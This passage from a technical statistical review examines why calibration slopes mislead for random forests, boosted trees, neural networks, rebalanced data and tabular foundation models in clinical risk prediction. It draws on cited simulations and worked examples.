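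The forest's training AUC of 1 and its training slope far above 1 have the same cause, although their usual interpretations contradict each other. The AUC suggests that the forest has overfitted badly, while the slope suggests that it has underfitted and that its predictions should be more extreme. The 63% of trees trained on a case give events higher predictions than non-events, and the other 37% keep the predictions away from 0 and 1. Any prediction short of 0 or 1 appears too moderate when compared with outcomes that are already known.

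### Nearly perfect in training, ordinary on new patients

After noticing this pattern in models for ovarian tumours, Barreñada and colleagues examined three medical data sets, using 70% of the patients for training and 30% for testing. Each outcome had several categories. The 8,398 women in the ovarian data, for example, had a benign tumour, a borderline tumour, stage I cancer, stage II–IV cancer or a metastasis from another organ. The study compared forests with 500 trees and a minimum node size of 2 against a multinomial logistic regression.

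They measured discrimination with the polytomous discrimination index. Given one random patient from each category, the index is the chance that the model correctly identifies the patient from a randomly chosen category. With five categories, guessing gives 0.20 and a perfect model gives 1.

| Data | Value for guessing | Forest, training | Forest, test | Regression, training | Regression, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
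| Ovarian tumour type | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Outcome after head injury | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Type of stroke | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

The forest's index for ovarian tumours dropped from 0.97 to 0.56, but it still beat the regression on the test data. In the other two data sets, the forest's training results were almost as good, but it did worse than the regression on new patients. Someone who had only the training results would have chosen the forest for all three data sets.

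Barreñada and colleagues plotted the predicted probabilities against two continuous predictors (age and the blood marker CA125 in the ovarian data). The regression's probabilities changed smoothly, whereas the forest's had sharp peaks around individual training events. Where many events lay close together, the peaks merged into a broad area of high risk that also held for new patients. Isolated peaks mostly reflected noise, but they probably did limited harm on the test data because a new patient rarely falls exactly on one.

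On the ovarian training data, the forest's high probabilities were too low and its low ones too high, as a slope above 1 implies. Calibration was much better on the test data. On the stroke data, it was poor in both the training and test sets, so better calibration on new patients isn't guaranteed.

### 192 simulated scenarios

Barreñada and colleagues also ran a simulation, because three data sets can't show which conditions produce a high or low slope. They created 48 kinds of data, all with an event rate of 20%. The predictors were either continuous or binary, and either uncorrelated or correlated at 0.4. There were 4 useful predictors, 16 useful predictors, or 4 useful ones with 12 that had no effect. The coefficients were equal or unequal, and the AUC of the true probabilities was 0.75 or 0.90. For each kind of data, they trained forests on 200 or 4,000 cases with a minimum node size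 of 2 or 20, which made 192 scenarios. Each scenario had 1,000 training sets, and they tested every forest on 100,000 new cases.

Median training slopes ranged from 1.10 to 19.4 across the scenarios, and median test slopes from 0.45 to 2.34. The rank correlation between the two was −0.11, so a forest with a higher training slope was no more likely to have a higher test slope. These are some of the medians:

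| Predictors | True AUC | Training cases | Minimum node size | Training AUC | Training slope | Test slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 continuous, correlated | 0.75 | 200 | 2 | 1.00 | 4.0 | 0.45 |
| 4 continuous, correlated | 0.75 | 200 | 20 | 0.98 | 3.5 | 0.60 |
| 16 binary, uncorrelated | 0.90 | 200 | 2 | 1.00 | 4.1 | 1.52 |
| 16 binary, uncorrelated | 0.90 | 200 | 20 | 0.98 | 5.6 | 2.34 |
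| 16 continuous, uncorrelated | 0.75 | 4,000 | 2 | 1.00 | 5.6 | 1.15 |
| 16 continuous, uncorrelated | 0.75 | 4,000 | 20 | 1.00 | 19.4 | 1.18 |
| 4 binary, correlated | 0.75 | 4,000 | 2 or 20 | 0.75 | 1.1 | 1.08 |

(The supplementary table of Barreñada and colleagues seems to have the two node sizes swapped, since it contradicts their text and figures. The sizes here follow the text.)

Training slopes of 4.0 and 4.1 went with test slopes of 0.45 and 1.52, so similar training slopes occurred both when predictions for new cases were too extreme and when they weren't extreme enough. With 16 continuous predictors, the training slope more than tripled between the two node sizes, while the test slope barely changed. The training slope of 5.6 in that pair is probably the value at which the software stopped, because the predictions separated the two outcomes completely or almost completely. In the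 last row, the four yes/no predictors allow only 16 combinations of values. With 4,000 cases, the trees can't isolate individual patients, so the training results are close to the test results.

The training AUC was somewhat more informative. Its rank correlation with the loss of discrimination (the true AUC minus the test AUC) was about 0.7. But the loss was usually small. In the 114 scenarios with a training AUC of at least 0.99, the median loss was 0.036 and the range was 0.003 to 0.13, so a nearly perfect training AUC can occur with almost no loss or a serious one. The median test slope was 0.92 in those scenarios and 1.10 in the others.

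Raising the minimum node size from 2 to 20 did not lower the median test slope in any of the 96 comparisons. The larger node size improved calibration for over-confident forests and worsened it for under-confident ones. With four continuous predictors, the slope moved from 0.45 to 0.60, closer to 1, but with 16 binary predictors it moved from 1.52 to 2.34, further from 1. The test AUC rose slightly in both examples, from 0.690 to 0.704 and from 0.823 to 0.833.

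Barreñada and colleagues conclude that analysts who want probabilities should avoid fully grown trees. They mention earlier proposals to set the minimum node size at 5% or 10% of the sample, and suggest tuning it with a measure that reflects calibration, such as the log-likelihood. When they tuned it this way, the best minimum was 8 for the ovarian tumour data, 261 for head injuries and 591 for strokes, so no single default would have suited all three medical data sets.

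### A test slope of 1 has no special meaning for a forest

If a logistic regression has the right form, its calibration slope on new cases from the same population approaches 1 as the training data grow. With 16 continuous predictors, a true AUC of 0.75 and 4,000 training cases, van Houwelingen and le Cessie's shrinkage formula gives a slope of about 0.97. Random forests trained on 4,000 such cases had slopes of up to 1.18, and across all scenarios with 4,000 training cases, the median slopes ranged from 0.63 to 2.15.

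Barreñada and colleagues therefore argue that a slope of 1 "does not appear to have a special meaning" for a forest. As evidence, they state that forests with a test slope above 1 after training on 200 cases had an even higher slope after training on 4,000. Their supplementary table only partly supports this. In 43 pairs of scenarios, the median slope was above 1 with 200 cases. With 4,000 cases, it was higher in 13 of these pairs (in one, it rose from 1.53 to 2.15) and lower in the other 30 (in one, it fell from 2.34 to 2.05). Of the 53 pairs that started below 1, 45 rose, and 12 of those ended above 1, including one that went from 0.67 to 1.15. Their conclusion still holds, because many slopes remained far from 1 with 4,000 cases and some had moved away from it.

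A simple model shows how this can happen. Averaging over leaves that contain dissimilar cases pulls predictions towards the overall event rate, while noise in the leaves spreads them out. Apart from a constant, the predicted log-odds are then L = cT + e, where c is a compression factor below 1, and T and e are again the true log-odds and the noise. The calibration slope on new cases is then roughly

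b ≈ c · var(T) / (c² · var(T) + var(e))

If T has a variance of 1, c is 0.5 and the noise has a variance of 0.25, the slope is 0.5 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 1. The forest halves the true differences between patients and adds a lot of noise, but their effects on the slope cancel. If more data cut the noise variance to 0.05, the slope rises to 1.67, even though the correlation between predicted and true log-odds improves from 0.71 to 0.91. If more data also weaken the compression, raising c to 0.8, the slope falls to 1.16. More data can therefore move the slope in either direction while the predictions improve.

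Both faults appear in the simulation. Barreñada and colleagues split the squared error of the forests' predicted probabilities into squared bias, which remains after averaging over the 1,000 training sets, and variance between training sets. In the scenario with the lowest test slope, 0.45, the variance was 0.016 and the squared bias was 0.001. In the scenario with the highest test slope, 2.34, the variance was 0.005 and the squared bias was 0.034.

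Two scenarios had the same test slope, 1.08, but very different errors in their predicted probabilities. The typical error was at most about 2 percentage points with four binary predictors and 4,000 training cases, but about 15 points with four uncorrelated continuous predictors, 200 training cases and a true AUC of 0.90. Taking a slope near 1 as proof that a forest hadn't overfitted would have missed this difference.

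The slope still describes the spread of a forest's predictions on new data. For example, *Prediction of vancomycin-resistant phenotype in ICU-onset sterile-site Enterococcus-positive cultures* reports a slope of 1.41 for its forest and interprets it as predictions clustering towards the mean. With a joint intercept of 0, a predicted 20% would correspond to an event rate of about 12%. That interpretation is sound because it doesn't depend on why the predictions cluster. But the slope doesn't show that the forest needs deeper trees or more training cases.

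All the simulation's data came from logistic models without curved effects or interactions, whereas analysts often choose a forest because they expect such effects. Barreñada and colleagues expected the omission to matter little, since a forest has to learn the shape of every effect from the data anyway. They compared only two sample sizes, so the simulation can't establish where the slope would settle with unlimited data. They also had to replace predictions of exactly 0, using 0.000005 when there were 200 training cases, and another value might have changed some of the slopes.

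The forests were also untuned, apart from the comparison of two node sizes. Tuning made a clear difference in *Random Forest Calibration* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2025). On simulated data with two predictors, a maximum tree depth of 4 gave better calibrated probabilities than a depth of 2 or 8. On 30 real data sets, a tuned forest often matched or beat the best methods for correcting a forest's probabilities afterwards. Shaker and Hüllermeier measured squared error, log-likelihood and a calibration error based on grouped predictions, but not the slope. Tuning would probably remove some of the extreme slopes in Barreñada and colleagues' simulation, but it can't make the training slope trustworthy.

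### The damage from correcting a forest with its training slope

If a forest's training slope is 3, multiplying every predicted log-odds by 3 corrects the slope on the training data but can make calibration worse on new data. Suppose the forest's probabilities on new data are right, so its slope there is 1. The correction changes a predicted log-odds of L to 3L, but the true log-odds are still L, so the slope on new data falls to 1/3.

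| Forest's prediction, correct on new data | After multiplying the log-odds by 3 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 7% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 98.5% |
| 90% | 99.9% |

Among 100 new patients with a corrected prediction of 98.5%, about 20 would not have the event. A doctor who relied on the 0.1% in the first row would send home patients whose real risk is 10%.

The usual checks would not reveal that the correction has ruined the model's calibration on new cases. Stretching the log-odds doesn't change the AUC. If the analyst refits the calibration regression to the corrected training predictions, the slope is exactly 1, the ideal value, because the correction came from those same cases.

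After this correction, the slope on new data equals the test slope divided by the training slope. For the simulated forests with slopes of 19.4 in training and 1.18 on new data, it would be 0.06. Ignoring the intercept, the correction would turn a prediction of 30% into less than one in ten million. The forests with slopes of 4.0 and 0.45 already gave predictions that were too extreme on new data, and the correction would make them more extreme, lowering the slope to 0.11. Any correction has to be estimated from predictions made without using the case's own outcome.

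### Out-of-bag predictions

A forest can produce such predictions without a separate data set. For each training case, the analyst averages the predictions of only the trees whose bootstrap samples did not include it, which gives an out-of-bag prediction. In the earlier example, this is 0.3 for both the event and the non-event, because the average leaves out the trees trained on each case's own outcome. The analyst then estimates the calibration slope and intercept with the same two regressions used for any other unseen cases.

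Janitza and Hornung (2018), in *On the overestimation of random forest's out-of-bag error*, point out two practical advantages of out-of-bag estimation. All the data contribute to the final forest, and the analyst fits only one forest. Ten-fold cross-validation requires fitting ten more, and the optimism bootstrap would need hundreds. The optimism bootstrap also fails for forests because of the same 63% overlap.

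Ruiz-Gazen and Villa (2008), in *Storms prediction*, show how much a random forest's measured performance depends on which predictions are evaluated. They used satellite measurements of clouds over France to predict which cloud systems would produce lightning. They trained a forest and a logistic regression on data from the summer of 2004, keeping five non-storm systems for every storm. The forest's ROC curve, which plots the share of storms detected against the share of false alarms among non-storms, was almost perfect for ordinary predictions on the training data but much worse for out-of-bag predictions. The ordinary training predictions also made the forest look better than the regression, but on data from the summer of 2005 the two models ranked the cloud systems very similarly.

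Software makes it easy to use the wrong predictions by accident. In R's randomForest package, calling the predict function without new data returns the out-of-bag predictions. Passing it the training data as new data returns predictions from all the trees, including those trained on the case being predicted.

Each out-of-bag prediction uses only about 37% of the trees, or 184 out of 500. Averages over fewer trees are noisier, which spreads the predictions out and can make the slope slightly lower than that of the full forest. Growing about 1,360 trees gives about 500 per out-of-bag prediction. In a forest of only ten trees, about 1% of cases appear in every bootstrap sample and so have no out-of-bag prediction.

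Small data sets pose a harder problem because out-of-bag predictions tend to be lower for events than for non-events, which biases the slope downwards. The same problem distorts leave-one-out cross-validation. With 20 cases, half of them events, and predictors that have no effect, the average out-of-bag prediction is about 47% for events and 53% for non-events. With 1,000 cases, the averages are 49.95% and 50.05%, and the bias almost vanishes.

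Janitza and Hornung measured the effect on error rates, though not on slopes, using simulated data and six sets of gene measurements from cancer patients. Out-of-bag predictions overestimated the error most when there were few cases, equal numbers of events and non-events, and many weak predictors with little correlation between them. The bias hardly affected which tuning settings ranked best. Janitza and Hornung recommend drawing a fixed share of the events and the same share of the non-events for every tree, without replacement. This gives every tree's sample the same event rate, and it made the error estimates less biased.

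These predictions are out-of-sample only for the growing of the trees. They don't undo leaks from selecting predictors on the full data or from repeated records of one patient. Encoding can cause a less obvious leak, for example when the analyst replaces each hospital's name with its event rate in the full training data. The outcome of a left-out case has then already influenced the trees. *Out of (the) bag* deals with a problem of this kind, the effect of encoding categorical predictors on out-of-bag samples. Any of these leaks is a reason to cross-validate the whole modelling process instead.

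## Slopes of boosted trees, neural networks and other learners on unseen data

Boosted trees and neural networks can be over-confident, under-confident or well calibrated on new cases, and an analyst can't predict which from the algorithm alone. It also depends on how long training ran, how many cases the learner had, and whether the analyst changed the mix of events and non-events before training.

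### Similar AUCs, very different slopes

Lynam, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Logistic regression has similar performance to optimised machine learning algorithms*, trained seven classifiers to tell type 1 from type 2 diabetes in adults. They used seven predictors, including age at diagnosis, body mass index and an antibody test, and trained on data from 960 people in Exeter, 135 of whom had type 1. They tuned the machine-learning algorithms by five-fold cross-validation, then tested all seven models on 504 people from a study in the Oxford area, 105 of whom had type 1.

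| Model | AUC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.92 | 1.495 | 0.046 |
| Random forest | 0.94 | 1.412 | 0.065 |
| Neural network | 0.94 | 0.995 | −0.031 |
| Boosted trees | 0.93 | 0.979 | −0.005 |
| Support vector machine | 0.94 | 0.914 | −0.028 |
| Logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.903 | −0.039 |
| Adaptive splines | 0.94 | 0.799 | 0.081 |

(A support vector machine draws a boundary between the classes, and a logistic curve then turns its scores into probabilities. Adaptive splines are a regression with bent lines in place of straight ones.)

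If the joint intercept were 0, a predicted 80% would correspond to an event rate of about 88% for the forest and 75% for the splines. Lynam and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the slopes. With 504 patients and an AUC of 0.94, the standard error would be about 0.10 for a slope near 1 and 0.14 for a slope of 1.41, assuming the predicted log-odds are roughly normally distributed among events and among non-events. The forest and the nearest-neighbour model were therefore almost certainly under-confident, but the differences between 0.90 and 1.00 could easily be due to chance.

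The intercepts stayed near 0 although type 1 diabetes was more common in Oxford (21%) than in Exeter (14%). The Oxford participants were younger at diagnosis, had a lower body mass index and more often had the antibody, so their predicted probabilities were also higher.

Boosting did much worse in a small Colombian cohort. Daza-Arana, Liscano and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sarcopenia*, predicted functional limitation in 130 adults with lasting symptoms after covid-19, 91 of whom had some limitation. On out-of-fold predictions, the slope was 0.486 for boosting, 0.954 for a random forest and 0.907 for ridge regression, with AUCs between 0.718 and 0.728. At a slope of 0.486, a tenfold difference in predicted odds corresponds to only a threefold difference in actual odds. The same rough calculation as before gives an interval of about 0.2 to 0.7 for boosting, so its over-confidence is unlikely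 to be due to chance. The forest's interval would be about 0.5 to 1.5, so its slope is weak evidence of good calibration. Only 39 people had no limitation, and Riley and colleagues' criteria would have required 566 participants for a regression with these eight predictors.

Large data sets also produce slopes both above and below 1. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained published models on ten clinical data sets. Gradient boosting had a slope of 1.19 for survival after sepsis and 0.87 for death within 48 hours in intensive care. The sepsis model had only three predictors and 110,204 admissions, so it had little room to overfit. A random forest predicting low blood sugar in intensive care had a slope of 0.11, despite 3.7 million measurements and an AUC of 0.88. Low blood sugar occurred in under 2% of those measurements, so many of the forest's predictions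 may have been exactly 0. If so, the slope would depend heavily on how the software clipped them.

The same system can also have a slope above 1 at one hospital and below 1 at another. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) tests a system for diagnosing appendicitis in children that combines a language model with a machine-learning classifier. In Regensburg, where the test was internal, the slope was 1.113 but the intercept was −2.936, so the predictions were far too high. In Düsseldorf, the slope was 0.513 and the intercept was −0.060. These results are for the hybrid system and provide little evidence about how well calibrated a language model's own yes/no probabilities would be.

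### Why longer training makes predictions more extreme

Boosting builds small decision trees one after another and adds their outputs on the log-odds scale. A neural network computes log-odds from layers of weighted sums, and training adjusts the weights in many small steps. Both methods usually minimise the log loss (the negative log-likelihood), which is −ln(p) for an event and −ln(1 − p) for a non-event, where p is the predicted probability of the event.

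The derivative of a case's log loss with respect to its log-odds L is p − y, so a step that reduces the loss moves L in the direction of the residual, y − p. For an event the residual is 1 − p, which is positive however high the prediction already is, so every such step raises the prediction. In a regression with few predictors, events and non-events with similar predictor values have residuals of opposite sign, which limit the log-odds once they balance. A flexible learner can separate the two outcomes in its training data, which removes this limit. The loss then keeps falling as the log-odds grow, just as the training slope of a fully grown forest has no finite maximum.

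Suppose a small training set has two groups of cases. The true event rates are 80% and 20%, but by chance every training case in the first group is an event and every one in the second is a non-event. The learner starts with log-odds of 0 and takes small gradient steps. If s is the step size multiplied by the number of steps, the first group's log-odds satisfy

L + e^L = s + 1

and the second group's are −L. On new cases the true log-odds are ±1.386, so the calibration slope is 1.386 / L.

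| Amount of training, s | Prediction for the first group | Calibration slope on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 3.13 |
| 4.4 | 80% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.64 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.20 |

Only the length of training differs between the rows. The AUC on new cases is the same in every row, because the first group always ranks above the second, but the slope falls from well above 1 to well below it.

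Many boosting programs move faster than this because they take Newton steps, dividing the sum of the residuals in a leaf by the sum of p(1 − p). In a leaf that contains only events, the step is 1/p, which is at least 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, 100 trees would add at least 10 to the log-odds of those cases unless a penalty or a limit on leaf size prevented this.

### Early stopping, penalties and averaging

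In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) analyse this process for a logistic regression with more parameters than training cases. They assume that the predictors are normally distributed and that the outcomes follow a logistic model but remain partly random. If training never stops, the coefficients grow without limit while their direction settles, and the average squared distance between predicted and true probabilities doesn't shrink to zero. With a well-chosen stopping point, that distance goes to zero as the number of cases grows.

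They also compare early stopping with a ridge penalty. For each stopping time there is a penalty strength at which the two sets of coefficients differ in size by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415, and in direction by at most 45 degrees. Stopping early therefore has an effect similar to a ridge penalty, but the match can be loose. The stopping point in the proofs depends on the true coefficients, so in practice an analyst has to choose it from held-out data. The bounds on size and direction hold for smooth, convex losses in general. The calibration results cover only logistic regression, but the same drift is likely in boosted trees and deep networks because they minimise the same loss and can also separate their training data.

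Stopping training too early leaves the predictions under-confident, as in the first row of the table. Log loss on held-out cases is a better guide to when to stop than AUC, which doesn't measure the spread of the predictions. Daza-Arana and colleagues tuned their ridge penalty on log loss for this reason. Lynam and colleagues tuned on AUC and still got slopes of 0.98 for boosting and 1.00 for the neural network, although tuning on AUC doesn't favour a slope near 1.

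The best stopping point for calibration isn't always the best one for separating events from non-events. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) proposes stopping training where the loss would be lowest after perfect recalibration, and then recalibrating the probabilities. In one theoretical example with penalised logistic regression, this reduces the final log loss by 2%.

Averaging the probabilities from several models has the opposite effect. It pulls the prediction towards the middle whenever the models disagree, and it moves the most extreme prediction the most. If two neural networks predict 99% and 60% for the same patient, their average is 79.5%, whereas averaging their log-odds would give 92%. A nearest-neighbour model averages the outcomes of several training cases, some with quite different risks from the new case. Forests do the same through their leaves, which fits the two highest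 slopes in the diabetes study, although noise can outweigh the effect.

### Rebalancing the classes shifts the intercept

When events are rare, many analysts balance the two classes before training. Random undersampling discards non-events, random oversampling duplicates events, and SMOTE creates artificial events by interpolating between real ones. All three raise the proportion of events in the training data, so the model learns an event rate that is too high.

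For undersampling, Bayes' theorem gives the size of the error. Suppose the analyst keeps every event and a random share β of the non-events. Among the kept cases with a true risk of p, the odds of the event are

p_s / (1 − p_s) = p / (β · (1 − p))

Taking logarithms gives

logit(p_s) = logit(p) + ln(1/β)

A model that learns these risks perfectly overestimates every patient's log-odds by ln(1/β), so in the original population its calibration intercept is ln(β) and its slope is 1. To balance the classes when the original event rate is π, the analyst sets β = π / (1 − π), which makes the intercept logit(π). This is −1.39 at an event rate of 20% and −3.89 at 2%. At the 2% event rate, a patient with a true risk of 10% gets a prediction of 84%.

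Andersen and colleagues trained each of their models on the original data and on data balanced in each of the three ways, then tested them on untouched data. Their intercepts seem to be joint intercepts, but the two kinds of intercept should nearly agree when the slope is close to 1.

| Model and outcome | Event rate | logit(π) | Original data | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
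| Logistic regression, coronary artery disease | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Neural network, self-reported diabetes | 13.9% | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees), undiagnosed diabetes | 4.0% | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Gradient boosting, death in intensive care | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.05 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

Undersampling produced roughly the predicted shift in all four models. Oversampling and SMOTE sometimes shifted the intercept much less, probably because a flexible learner can fit the extra events within small regions around the real ones and leave its predictions elsewhere almost unchanged. Across all the data sets, no method systematically improved the AUC.

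Giving events extra weight in the loss function has the same effect as duplicating them. The logistic regression for cardiovascular death had a calibration intercept of −3.30 even on the original data. Full balancing would produce about the same intercept at an event rate of 3%, which suggests that the model already weighted the classes.

Rebalancing can also damage the slope. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, simulated 18 scenarios with event rates of 50%, 20% or 2%, 8 or 16 predictors, and half, exactly or twice the minimum sample size. In each scenario they generated 2,000 training sets and tested every model on ten times as many cases as it was trained on. These are median slopes with eight predictors and the minimum sample size, which was 247 patients at an event rate of 20% and 1,797 at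 2%:

| Model | 20% events: original | Under-sampled | Over-sampled | 2% events: original | Under-sampled | Over-sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Support vector machine | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 1.41 | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| Random forest | 1.27 | 1.26 | 1.10 | 0.63 | 1.18 | 0.53 |
| XGBoost | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.25 |

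Undersampling lowers the slope of a regression because it discards data. At an event rate of 2%, the 1,797 patients include about 36 events, so the balanced training set has about 72 patients. Oversampling keeps all the patients but repeats each event about 49 times. Carriero and colleagues tuned XGBoost by cross-validation after oversampling, so copies of the same event could appear in both the training and the held-out folds. Tuning then favours settings that overfit these copies, which may explain the slope of 0.25.

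The slopes in the table also varied with the event rate, which is another reason not to assume that an algorithm always errs in the same direction. Without any rebalancing, the forest's slope fell from 1.27 at an event rate of 20% to 0.63 at 2%, while the support vector machine's rose. Undersampling brought both slopes closer to 1 at the lower event rate, but the predictions were then far too high on average.

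Carriero and colleagues also tested two ensembles with built-in undersampling. At an event rate of 20%, the median intercept was −1.27 for RUSBoost and −1.3 for EasyEnsemble, close to the −1.39 that the formula predicts. Their slopes were 1.52 and 2.31. EasyEnsemble averages many models, so a slope that high is unsurprising. (The results table prints every median intercept as "<0.01", apparently a formatting error affecting negative numbers.)

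If undersampling keeps a fraction β of the majority class, subtracting ln(1/β) from the log-odds should undo its effect, but this can fail for random forests. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, used this correction to predict wildfires in part of Alberta, where fewer than one in a thousand cases was a fire. The predicted number of fires for 2012 to 2016 differed by more than 40% between forests, depending on β and on how many predictors the trees considered at each split.

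In the simulation with β = 0.03, two forests had almost the same average prediction before the correction, and their highest predictions were 98.4% and 95.2%. The correction changed those to 64.9% and 37.3%. The error arises because the formula assumes that the forest's probabilities are right for the balanced data. Near 100%, a small error in the probability is a large error in the odds, and when the correction lowers the prediction, that becomes a large error in the probability too.

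### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a neural network pretrained on millions of simulated data tables. It takes the user's development data as a prompt, without fitting any parameters to them, and returns a probability for each new patient. Such a model might avoid the overfitting that comes with small samples. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* tests this in a simulation registered in October 2026, before the main run.

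The simulation compares TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2 with FLIC, a logistic regression with Firth's penalty and a correction that makes the average prediction equal the observed event rate. The 48 main scenarios all have eight predictors but differ in event rate (3%, 10% or 30%) and number of development patients (200, 500, 1,000 or 3,000). They also differ in how risk depends on the predictors. In some, the true log-odds are linear in the predictors, curved, or affected by interactions. In the rest, the risk follows an asymmetric curve instead of the logistic one.

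With each patient's true risk, p*, in place of the outcome, the estimating equations of the calibration regression become:

Σ (p* − q) = 0

Σ L · (p* − q) = 0

The coefficient is the true calibration slope for those patients. With 1,000 test patients and 100 events, an ordinary slope would have a standard error of about 0.10 from the randomness of the outcomes.

With 200 patients and an event rate of 10%, FLIC had median slopes between 0.72 and 0.75 across the four kinds of data, and TabICLv2 between 0.83 and 0.85. TabPFN-3.5 tended to be under-confident, with median slopes from 1.02 to 1.19 over the scenarios with 200 or 500 patients. Mitra-v2's slope was close to 1 in half of those scenarios and too uncertain to classify in the rest. At an event rate of 3%, 200 patients include only about six events, and FLIC's median slope fell to 0.53 when the true log-odds were linear. This was the only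 scenario in which the foundation models' slopes were clearly closer to 1 than FLIC's by more than the study's margin of about 10%. Each foundation model was equivalent to FLIC within that margin in 36 or 37 of the 48 scenarios.

The study also counts how many individual models came near the ideal values. A model qualifies if its slope and intercept are both within 0.1 of the ideal and its average prediction is within one percentage point of the true average (0.3 points at an event rate of 3%). With 3,000 development patients, these shares qualified:

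| Event rate | FLIC, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 35–50% | 1–3% |
| 10% | 63–78% | 8–13% |
| 30% | 75–83% | 29–39% |

Riley and colleagues' minimum sample sizes for these scenarios ranged from 323 to 1,845, so 3,000 patients is more than the usual standard requires. Much of the failure at a 3% event rate is due to sampling error. A sample of 3,000 has about 90 events, so the standard error of the log-odds of the event rate is about 0.11. Roughly a third of samples would therefore miss the limit for the intercept even if the slope were perfect. Pretraining can't supply information about how common the event is in a particular population.

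Most of TabICLv2's poor result seems to come from its built-in "temperature" of 0.9. TabICLv2 divides the network's raw outputs by this number before a softmax function turns them into probabilities. With two classes, this divides every log-odds by 0.9 and so multiplies the calibration slope by 0.9. A model that would have had a slope of 1 instead has a slope of 0.9, at the edge of the permitted range, and more data won't move it away. With 3,000 patients and an event rate of 10%, raising the temperature to 1.0 brought TabICLv2's slope close to 1 and increased the share of its models that qualified from 8–13% to 62–71%.

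The temperature also changes the intercept when events are rare, because dividing negative log-odds by 0.9 lowers almost every prediction. A prediction of 3% becomes 2.1%. At a 3% event rate, with 3,000 patients, TabICLv2's median intercept was between 0.25 and 0.30. TabPFN-3.5 uses a temperature of 1.0. Changing it to 0.9 made its intercept worse in five of eight scenarios and had an unclear effect in the other three.

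The 48 scenarios may understate the advantage of pretraining. The study's 1,000 further designs had randomly chosen settings and up to 30 predictors. Each foundation model's slope was closer to 1 than FLIC's by more than the margin in an estimated 55–63% of these designs, and further from 1 in an estimated 4–5%. The foundation models' gains in calibration error on the probability scale were mostly in small samples with many predictors.

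All the models were poorly calibrated when the population changed. In data from CRASH-2, a trial in bleeding trauma patients, every model developed on 3,000 patients gave over-confident predictions at hospitals not included in its development data, with median slopes from 0.70 to 0.85. In a stroke trial, 80% of the development patients had died or were dependent on others after six months, compared with 55% of the test patients. Every model's median intercept in the test patients was between −1.1 and −1.5, whatever the size of the development sample.

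## What a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 can hide

A model can have a calibration slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 on new data while every predicted probability is wrong. A slope of 1 alone allows even more error, because the slope doesn't change when all the predictions are too high or too low by the same amount on the log-odds scale.

### The slope reported alone

When Stevens and Poppe shifted the blood-pressure equation by 30 mm Hg, it likewise kept its slope of 1.015, although every prediction was too high. Of the 33 validation papers in their review, nine reported the intercept as well as the slope, six used another measure of the average error, and 17 relied on the slope alone. Only nine of the 33 were internal validations, so at least eight of the 17 must have tested a model on external data, where the average error is most likely to be large.

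The ADNEX model for ovarian tumours would also look well calibrated if a paper reported only its slope of 0.93 (95% interval 0.83 to 1.05, from Van Calster and colleagues). But its intercept was 0.81, and there were 23% more malignant tumours than predicted. The average prediction was about 40%, while 49% of the women had a malignant tumour. A positive intercept means that the predictions are too low. Lane's review describes it as a sign of over-confidence on average, so a reader of that review might correct the model in the wrong direction.

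Some researchers judge calibration by whether the slope reaches a cut-off. *External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model*, a test at two Kenyan hospitals, counted any slope of 0.7 or more as good calibration. It estimated the slope from a plot of deciles. The rule has no upper limit, so a slope of 3 would also count as good.

*Synthetic but Not Realistic* (2026) treats a slope of 1 as "perfect calibration". It sorts cases into 20 bins by predicted risk and fits a line through the origin to the bins' observed and predicted rates, so there is no intercept to report. Suppose half the cases have a predicted risk of 20% and an observed rate of 40%, and the other half have a predicted risk of 40% and an observed rate of 30%. The slope of the line is then

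(0.2 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.3) / (0.2² + 0.4²) = 1

The predictions are far too low for half the cases and too high for the others, and they rank the two halves in the wrong order.

### An ideal slope and intercept with an average error of 9 points

Reporting the intercept as well as the slope rules out an error in the average prediction, but not much else. For a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, the estimating equations require only that the errors, y − p, sum to zero and that they also sum to zero when weighted by the predicted log-odds. Many patterns of error meet both conditions. In this example, each group has 100 cases:

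| Predicted probability | Predicted events | Observed events | Error | Log-odds × error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 15 | +5 | −10.99 |
| 30% | 30 | 17 | −13 | +11.01 |
| 70% | 70 | 83 | +13 | +11.01 |
| 90% | 90 | 85 | −5 | −10.99 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 0 | about 0 |

The slope is 1.00 and the intercept is 0, but the predictions are wrong by 9 percentage points on average. The joint test of the slope and intercept finds no evidence of miscalibration (p > 0.99). The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which compares observed with expected events in each group, does (chi-square = 21.7, 4 degrees of freedom, p = 0.0002).

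The observed log-odds in the four groups are −1.73, −1.59, 1.59 and 1.73. They barely change between predictions of 10% and 30%, where the local slope is 0.11, but rise steeply between 30% and 70%, where the local slope is 1.87. The predictions are over-confident at both ends and under-confident in the middle, and these errors offset each other to give a calibration slope of 1.

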